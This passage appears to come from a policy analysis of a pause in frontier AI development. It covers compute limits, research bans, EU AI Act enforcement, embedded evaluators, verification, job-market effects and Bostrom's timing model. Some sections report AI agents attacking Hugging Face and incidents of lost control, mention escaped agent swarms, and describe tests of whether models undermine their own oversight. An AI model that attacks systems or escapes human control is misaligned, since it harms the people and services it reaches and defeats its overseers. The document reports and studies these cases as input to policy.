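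AI models could also do some of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. A year later, by METR's estimate, AI accounted for most of Anthropic's speed-up. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once dangerous systems exist, controls on training matter less and governments have to control how people run those systems. An approved model on an inference-only chip can't train its successor, but it may be able to write the code for one, which somebody could then test on a few old chips.

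Efficiency would probably rise more slowly during a halt, but nobody knows how much more slowly. A threefold gain each year is a reasonable assumption for planning. A treaty that works only if progress is much slower than that would be risky.

### Banning research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They consider it unavoidable here because a single discovery on the scale of the transformer could cancel two years of falling limits without warning. Their draft would also ban work on methods that would let developers avoid the monitored data centres by training a model across many small sites.

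Enforcing the ban means watching people as well as machines. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes similar inspections inside laboratories as a way to start without new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Keeping track of that many people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, millions know the basics, and a team of three with a new idea could work outside the leading companies.

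The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody produced it, even outside government. The courts never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. The United States controlled the export of strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, but the programmer Phil Zimmermann released his PGP software in 1991 and copies soon spread abroad. Training methods are more like encryption than bombs, because people can try them without a restricted material like uranium.

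A research ban could also obstruct the work that the halt is supposed to make time for. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too, and an official would have to decide whether to count it as alignment or capability research. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but evaluations are only a small part of alignment research.

Plan A would instead make research open. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this on the grounds that people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. Openness would also make it harder for one company to gain a secret lead. But a covert project could read the same papers and skip years of experiments.

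The value of a research ban depends on how long the halt has to last. For a five-year halt, the MIRI draft's low compute limit might be enough by itself if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, since a legal run still couldn't match the model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For a decade, or if Epoch's sixfold figure is right, the halt would depend heavily on the research ban. The hardwired pause relies mainly on controlling chips, which is easier to reconcile with free inquiry, but discoveries could end it early.

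### Catching up when a halt ends

Critics of long pauses often worry about an *overhang*, the capacity for progress that builds up unused while developers are barred from training larger models. A commenter at AI Impacts expects computing power to keep getting cheaper whether or not the frontier pauses. Better methods would accumulate too. If efficiency rose threefold a year for ten years, the first unrestricted run could use 59,000 times as much effective compute as the last run before the halt, without any more chips. If limits on research held the gain to 1.3-fold a year, an invented figure, the jump would be about 14-fold.

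The danger of such a jump is its speed, because developers could skip several generations of models that researchers would otherwise have studied one at a time, and the adaptation buffer for some hazards could shrink to almost nothing. The jump wouldn't put AI ahead of where it would have been without a halt, since compute and efficiency would both have grown in the meantime.

The hardwired pause would partly limit how fast AI development could catch up afterward, because few training chips would be left. Factories would have to start making them again, so the largest training runs would return gradually. The MIRI draft leaves existing chips in place, which allows a faster restart, but it lets the United States and China limit how many new chips are made each year. It also suggests lifting the restrictions only once there is a cautious, internationally monitored project to build advanced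 AI. Plan A would leave the least catching up to do because it never stops development completely.

These answers assume that governments end the halt on purpose. *AI breakout time* uses the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as its precedent, which was designed to lengthen the time Iran would need to build a bomb. The agreement broke down under political pressures that had little to do with that design, and the United States left it in 2018. If an AI treaty collapsed in the same way after five years, developers would have five years of untested ideas and strong reasons to hurry. A treaty should therefore include a plan for restarting slowly, and governments should work on the most urgent defences first in case the halt ends early.

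### Which hazards a halt would postpone

A halt can't postpone the hacking that GLM-5.3 already makes possible, but it would still help defenders somewhat, because attackers' tools would improve more slowly while maintainers worked through their backlog. At the rate maintainers patched flaws between May and November 2026, they would need almost four years to clear the open-source reports already waiting in November. Without a halt, several new generations of models would add to the backlog in that time.

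An international halt has the clearest advantage over an American one for capabilities that only closed models have, such as Astra's more advanced hacking skills. If the leaders stop alone, open-weight developers reach that level within months. If the MIRI draft binds everyone, nobody may train a new open model at that level until training methods are efficient enough to do it with fewer than 10²⁴ operations. For a model that originally took 5 × 10²⁶, that takes between 1.5 and 5.7 years. Further training of existing open models could get there sooner, and a thief could make the capability public in a day. The same applies to models that help novices make known biological weapons, unless an open-weight model can already do this.

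A halt postpones both the first and the public arrival of capabilities that no model has yet, including Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for new biological weapons, the full automation of AI research, and superintelligence. Even a halt that ended halfway through could give enough time for the new federal rules on DNA screening and for Sentinel Bio's 2030 goals. Under Plan A, some of these capabilities would probably still arrive during the decade. AI that can do most paid work by the mid-2030s can presumably also do much of a leading virologist's work, so screening, masks and clean air would have to be ready years before 2040.

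## Building rules and inspection before the next models arrive

An American slowdown or an international halt would need rules, and inspectors to check that companies obey them. Governments would have to set up most of this during the delay. The record so far suggests setting up rules and inspection can take anywhere from a month to seven years.

### Sixty-three months from proposal to enforcement

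The European Union has been writing AI rules for longer than any other large government. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and set duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It set no duties for general-purpose models like GPT-4. Legislators added those duties during three years of negotiation.

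| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Governments give final approval | May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for most high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 79 |
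| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them back in July 2026.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that for a year, the Commission couldn't enforce duties that developers of general-purpose models already had. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rules can fall further behind than calendar months suggest. At the roughly doubled speed that METR found at Anthropic, the 16-month postponement of the main high-risk duties would allow as much progress as more than two and a half years at the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and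 October, or roughly one every six weeks.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, ask for access to models, evaluate them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff when these powers began. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions some outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts, a scientific adviser from Oxford and a whistleblower channel.

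The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

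Asking questions is the easiest part of enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter in which three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call on the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results itself.

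More staff would help with that, but the Commission also has to be willing to use its powers. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the Commission of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strong enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months, a period ending by early February 2027, would probably set the tone for years.

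### Faster arrangements

Voluntary arrangements can start much sooner. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers with access like an employee's, work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive that access by 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Amodei's promise.

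| Institution | Agreed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | In operation, but voluntary |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Announced, with no public record of its use |
| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Working at Anthropic; pilot programme at OpenAI |

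The two state laws mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Congress could still override them. Mowshowitz says new federal proposals to block state AI rules at least offer some national regulation in return, unlike the 2025 attempt. He and Amodei want a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead bars states from going further, companies might never face the Illinois audits.

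Under the accord, AI companies promised the White House that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites that promise as one reason for its new programme, but a company can abandon the promise without breaking the law.

In November, Amodei applauded the White House for taking steps to establish the incident channel with China. Governments can build such channels quickly. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. Arranging a secure line and a list of officials is easier than persuading a government to tell its main rival that it has lost control of a model.

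### What the evaluators can see

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its findings, although Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive ones.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo Research may speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI replies that no standards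 for such assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right. One term does protect the public, though. Apollo may describe the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), so readers will at least know what its team couldn't examine.

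Even good access is of limited use without enough people and good methods. Three of the researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. A longer visit would have let the team read more of the material themselves, but someone still has to develop those methods.

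METR's study of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, nearly twice the average interval between Anthropic's three unreleased models. At that pace, inspectors who study one model at a time will fall further behind with each new one. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the METR study, so it could allow time for one serious inspection of each important model, provided there are enough inspectors.

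Europe doesn't have enough people to inspect frontier models. Apollo has assigned six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or control. If every such investigation needed a team that size, the AI Office's 36 staff could complete 18 a year if they did nothing else. That might cover two questions about each new Anthropic model, leaving almost nobody to examine any other developer.

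### How soon inspectors could verify an agreement

An international agreement needs *verification*, a way for each country to check that the others are complying. Estimates of how long verification would take to set up depend on how much certainty governments want. The AI Frontiers essay on an international slowdown says it could begin with almost no technical delay, because inspectors could start with interviews and records.

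Arms control offers some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and inspectors began work the following July. Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and inspections didn't start until 1997. But both treaties followed years of negotiation, and inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can tell what a computer is calculating.

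Governments that don't trust interviews and records would want equipment that shows what the chips are doing. They could attach monitoring devices to existing machines or require new chips to keep a secure record of their use. If engineers need two years to design and test such a chip, and the chips already in use last another four years after it goes on sale, full coverage would take six years. These figures are illustrative, and any date is partly a guess because rival countries have never run such a system for AI.

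Rough verification might therefore be possible within months, while verification that could detect a determined cheat would probably take several years. An agreement could start with the rough kind and tighten its rules as the equipment improved. But the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and OpenAI doesn't yet let even friendly researchers from its own country read its staff's messages.

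### Whether governments use quiet time

Supporters of a delay argue that it would let slow institutions catch up. Sceptics reply that governments act only under pressure, so they would be just as unprepared after a quiet year.

The Digital Omnibus is good evidence for the sceptics. It postponed the high-risk duties, officially because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission had asked for the standards in 2023, and the people responsible missed a deadline that everybody had known about for two years.

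The same law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a measure added after a scandal over such images from X's chatbot, Grok. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, four months after the Omnibus entered into force. That day, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission acted before its guidelines were final, and it will still be collecting comments on them in January. Some of the national authorities that weren't ready to supervise hiring software now have to enforce this ban.

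However, the postponement is less relevant to frontier AI than it seems, because the postponed duties concern areas like recruitment, credit and medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models, which cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, kept their original dates.

Those duties are also the best evidence that quiet years can be useful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the middle of July 2026, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. No legislature could have written such powers in three weeks. The Commission could question OpenAI in August because legislators had written them between 2021 and 2024, when most voters had little interest in the subject.

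Early laws also have drawbacks. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and still missed the main dangers. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, modelled on American aircraft regulation. He says Mythos has made many policymakers more willing to act, but he worries that even their new measures are at least a year behind the technology.

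Laws written in alarm can be too broad. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information on the internet. Time improved the bill, and the version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a criminal.

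A simple condition shows when a delay would help. Let *p* be the month in which pressure makes a government start work, *L* the months it needs, and *h* the month in which the hazard becomes public. The rules are ready if

*p* + *L* ≤ *h*.

A halt that moves *h* back by six months gains nothing if it also delays by six months the shock that would have made the government act. A halt in 2023 might have done that. By December 2026, the government is already under pressure to act. California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres were part of the reason, Uuk notes. All of a delay that starts now could therefore be useful, unless the calm makes politicians lose interest.

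The New York law took effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. If Congress passed a similar federal law today, on the same schedule, a hazard six months beyond the frontier would become public about five and a half months before the law took effect, assuming no halt. With an American halt, the hazard would become public in month 18 or 19, just as the law began to apply, according to the estimates for Chinese developers working alone. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, and if it took even three months to do so, the hazard would again become public before the rules applied.

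A government can make better use of a delay by fixing deadlines and money in advance. The Omnibus does part of this. Its new dates don't depend on whether the standards are finished, so Legal 500 warns that companies can't count on another extension. Countries are also setting up some of the missing institutions. Germany had named its main supervisory authority by November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), though the Act's deadline was August 2025.

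### How diffusion changes the pressure and the coverage

A halt at the frontier would make warnings about AI rarer, since most of the alarm in 2026 came from closed models, especially Mythos and the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The spread of open-weight models might still keep up the political pressure for rules. If ordinary criminals used them to shut down hospitals, voters would demand action despite the halt. But that pressure would come only after people had been harmed.

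Diffusion also reduces what rules for a few developers can achieve. Suppose Congress required a licence for the most capable models, and five American companies needed one. The licence could stop all five from selling a model that helps people make weapons, but this would protect nobody once a foreign developer published equivalent weights. The rule would lose its value against loss of control more gradually. If ten unlicensed developers reached the same level, inspectors would still reduce the risk at five of the fifteen developers that could lose control of a model.

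The AI Act also has a fixed threshold, which will become less effective as training becomes more efficient, like the limits in a halt treaty. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer who needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model today could train an equally capable one below the threshold in about two years if efficiency triples each year, or in about 15 months if it rises sixfold each year. The Commission can add models below the threshold to its list of systemic-risk models, but it has to find out about them first.

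Embedded evaluators have the same limit, because a METR team in San Francisco can't examine a model that Moonshot is training in China. Their reports might even help followers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November study partly by saying that explaining the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. A regulator could read the full version in private, but Congress hasn't created one with the power to demand it.

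### What is still useful afterwards

Incident response loses the least value as open-weight models improve. A team that helps a hospital restore its computers doesn't need to know whether the attacker used a licensed model, and it becomes more useful as attacks become more common. The channel with China would also remain useful, since an escaped swarm of agents could cross borders no matter who built it.

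Liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness, can apply to any number of companies without a licence for each. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep it alongside regulation, and Amodei says obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Courts can act against a hosting company that ignores obvious abuse of an open-weight model, but they can do much less about an anonymous criminal or a foreign developer with no assets in the country. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, which is a good reason not to rely on liability alone.

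Inspection of large computing sites is useful as long as the most dangerous new systems need such sites. Inspectors could notice a training run that goes well beyond the current frontier, or thousands of copies of a large model working together, even if they were run by a new developer that had never applied for a licence. They wouldn't notice someone running a single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server. So inspection could still protect against first arrival after it had stopped protecting against the misuse of older models.

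Regulators can also act where people obtain a tool, as the Commission did when it questioned the app stores. Apple can remove an app that undresses people in photographs, whichever model it uses. Someone who knows how to run an open-weight image model at home can still make such pictures, but most people don't know how.

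## Economic and social adjustment, and what waiting costs

Hospitals and software maintainers want to be ready before a dangerous capability spreads. In the wider economy, businesses and workers adjust partly as AI spreads, because they learn what it can do for them by using it. Some of those workers can also lose their jobs as it spreads. A delay at the frontier is less obviously valuable for the economy than for hacking or biology, and it postpones some of the gains people hope for in work and medicine.

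### Avoiding, defending against and remedying job losses

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. The paper describes three kinds of adaptation. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use of AI less likely, *defence* keeps that use from doing initial harm, and *remedy* limits the wider effects of that harm. The paper's main examples are election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the three categories also fit employment.

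Suppose an accounting firm considers giving its trainees' work to an AI model. A tax credit for employing trainees might persuade it not to, which would be avoidance. If the firm goes ahead, it could defend the trainees' jobs by teaching them work that the model does badly. If it dismisses them, unemployment benefits could remedy part of the loss. Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation could exceed the lost wages.

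*Resilience* here means a society's capacity to adapt by continuing to identify risks, choose responses and check whether those responses work. Acting early matters for jobs because a major disruption of the labour market could cause mass discontent and instability, which governments would find harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. American unemployment insurance generally pays only people with a recent work history, so it already excludes graduates who have never been hired.

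### How far businesses have got

Surveys give very different figures for how many businesses use AI, partly because they ask different questions. Until October 2025, the US government's main survey asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. Since November 2025 it has asked about use "in any business function", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The new wording covers more kinds of use, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable.

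Under the Census survey's new wording, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The figure was 22% by the end of July, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) gives much higher figures for its region. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) present the latest results from the consultancy McKinsey's worldwide survey of managers and employees.

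| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Whether the firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% in winter 2025–26, 22% in July 2026 |
| New York Fed | Whether the firm used AI in its business processes in the past six months, not counting search alone | 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers, August 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Whether the organisation is scaling AI agents in at least one function | 27% in 2025, 40% in 2026 |
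| Tinkoff and colleagues, all organisations | Whether AI has had any effect on earnings before interest and taxes | 37% in 2026, about the same in 2025 |

Most of this use is shallow. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, such as sales. At the typical service firm using AI in the New York region, only 17% of workers use it.

The flat 37% is surprising, because 80% of McKinsey's respondents say AI has made them more productive. But it covers organisations of every size, and smaller ones have not expanded their use of agents (22% in both years), so it doesn't show that agents failed to pay off at large firms. The flat share seems unlikely to hide growing gains among firms that already had some, since the share reporting a large effect on earnings also stayed at about 6%.

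### The gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. The most worrying figure about jobs is for people aged 22 to 25, whose employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

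AI may not be the cause of the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are often the ones that moved furthest towards remote work, where beginners are presumably harder to train. When the study accounted for both AI exposure and remote work, remote work still predicted a fall in junior hiring, while the effect of AI largely disappeared (University of Warwick, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*). A separate study by the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers*, 2026).

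The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed occupations in the US and UK, but in those studies the change also dates from 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, which probably discouraged hiring as well.

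Remote work explains the latest figures less well, because the gap kept widening into 2026, years after most offices had changed their working arrangements. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, so they don't cover the 2026 figures. Most likely, something other than AI started the decline and AI now contributes to it, though neither study can prove this.

Employers seem to be adjusting more by changing how many people they hire than by laying people off. Of the service firms using AI in the New York region, 4% had laid people off because of it in the past six months, 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more. Just over a third had retrained workers, mostly to do their existing jobs better. Such retraining helps protect people who already have jobs, but not those who can't get a first one.

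### Whether firms could catch up during a halt

A commentary in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, welcomes a slowdown as a chance for companies to catch up with AI. It compares AI to electricity, which existed long before anyone redesigned factories around electric motors. Companies similarly have to connect models to their own data, reorganise work and teach managers to delegate to AI, all of which takes longer than developing a new model.

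The surveys support the claim that firms have plenty left to absorb, but a halt of a few months would be short compared with the time they need. Adoption rose by about half a percentage point a month between November and July. At that rate, six months would add 3 points, and it would take almost five years for half of American firms to be using AI. Firms also expected a 3-point rise in the six months after July, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that such plans were accurate in the first half of 2025. Adoption could still speed up, and not every firm needs AI. About half of the New York region's non-adopters said it didn't suit their kind of work.

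Other problems also hold firms back more than the fast-moving frontier does. More than a third of the non-adopters were worried about privacy or security, a similar share were worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills. A halt wouldn't give them those staff, but it would make advanced training more useful. Tran reports that such courses go out of date quickly as the tools change. However, most of the 40 businesses that had applied for South Dakota's training grants by the end of July wanted basic AI skills, which probably change much less from one model to the next.

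Disruption could continue throughout the halt. Let *a* be the share of firms that use AI, and *s* the share of their work that it takes over. If all firms were alike, the share of all work that AI takes over would be

*a* × *s*.

A halt limits *s* but not *a*. If *a* rose from 22% to 28% in a year while *s* stayed the same, the amount of work AI takes over would grow by 27% with no new models. *s* would probably rise too, because firms are still finding uses for the models they have and open-weight developers would keep releasing better ones.

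In the McKinsey survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, up from 32% a year earlier. Those expectations may well be too high, since only about half as many organisations reported cuts as had expected them the year before.

For a young person looking for work, a halt would slow change more than it would bring relief. Its main value would be to give legislators time to set up better benefits or hiring subsidies, but they often need more than a year to act.

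### What a halt would postpone

Existing models would keep providing many of AI's benefits during a delay. Montana pays for AI training at rural hospitals and clinics, where overworked staff can use AI to fill in forms and find medical research. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Neither use requires a more capable model. Open-weight models can do much of this work and should also help the roughly 20% of organisations that said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

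Other benefits do require stronger models. About a quarter of non-adopters in the New York region said AI wasn't yet good enough to help them. A halt would also delay any treatment that only a more capable system could discover, and the treatment would still need years of clinical trials after its discovery. If a follower built the necessary system first, the treatment would be delayed by less than the length of the halt.

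A halt could also hurt investors. The National acknowledges that the frontier companies' prospects affect the US stock market and support huge spending on infrastructure, but expects business customers to keep the AI economy going. That is plausible for a halt of several months but much less so for a decade, because investors have paid for many of the new data centres expecting better models.

### Whether a freeze protects the leading companies

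Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics worry a slowdown would strengthen the frontier companies just as many others are trying to catch up. The companies with the best models would keep their customers without having to improve their products, and new rules could be expensive for a start-up to follow.

Bernardi and colleagues list lower market concentration among the benefits of publishing model weights. If only the American leaders stopped, Chinese developers would match them in about half a year, by the Institute for Progress's figures. Customers would then have a comparable open-weight model that any hosting company could offer, which would weaken the leaders' position.

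The critics have a better case against a freeze that binds everyone. Under MIRI's draft treaty, it could be years before anyone could legally train a new model to match the best closed ones. Companies that already had such models could meanwhile sell them without facing new competitors. Governments could respond by making those companies license their models or by limiting their prices.

Even a good open-weight model doesn't give a small business everything a large business has. A free model is of limited use if nobody at the firm knows how to run it. Large organisations are already well ahead in using agents, and cost was among the reasons that non-adopters in the New York region mentioned least.

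### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The greatest benefit a halt might postpone is a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has long written about the danger of human extinction, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die during a delay. Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today.

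He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. Safe superintelligence would permanently lower their risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as *x* is below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. People's annual risk of death is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best time to wait, in years, is

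*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waiting times:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Waiting achieves little if research hardly reduces the risk, and a short wait achieves most of the reduction if research works very quickly.

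These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Discounting has a similar effect. Someone who values each year of life 3% less than the year before gives little weight to distant centuries, and should prefer launching at once to never launching only if the risk is below 44%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence might be much better as well as longer, which generally favours an earlier launch.

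Counting future generations could change the answer completely, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

From the perspective he adopts, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers can build such a system and then, if necessary, pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system. But someone could steal the system during the pause, and it might already be dangerous inside the developer's own data centre. A company that paused alone could also wait only as long as its lead lasted, which Bostrom puts at a few months.

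### How fast the risk has to fall

A month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by enough to make up for the benefits it postpones. Bostrom's model gives an exact break-even point. If the present risk is *P*, each year of a short delay has to lower it by at least

*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

The first term is the share of people who would die while waiting, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have saved them. The second is a small allowance for the time everyone lives during the delay.

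However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant risk of 1/40 a year implies that 2.5% of people die in the first year, but at 170,000 deaths a day in a population of about 8.2 billion, the real figure is about 0.76%. The next table uses both rates, without discounting.

| Risk today | Monthly fall needed, Bostrom's death rate | Monthly fall needed, actual death rate |
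|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.16 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.10 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |

If someone puts the risk of launching today at 20%, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to about 19%, even at Bostrom's higher death rate. If they start at 5%, the risk has to fall to about 3.8%, a reduction of almost a quarter. The case for a short delay therefore depends heavily on how dangerous a launch would be today. Nobody has measured how much a month of alignment research reduces that danger.

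The break-even point also differs from person to person. To justify waiting for somebody with five years to live, a 20% risk would have to fall by about 1.3 percentage points a month, eight times the rate needed for Bostrom's average person. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting and should accept a delay for any reduction in risk. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor usually favours an earlier launch.

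His model has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out followers, who affect both the benefits and the risk. If they keep their full speed, as in the last case of the worked illustration, a 12-month halt postpones the benefits by only 6 months. But the halt then has to reduce the risk from the follower's system to be worthwhile. If that system's developer has ignored the leaders' safety methods, the delay could lead to deaths without making anyone safer.
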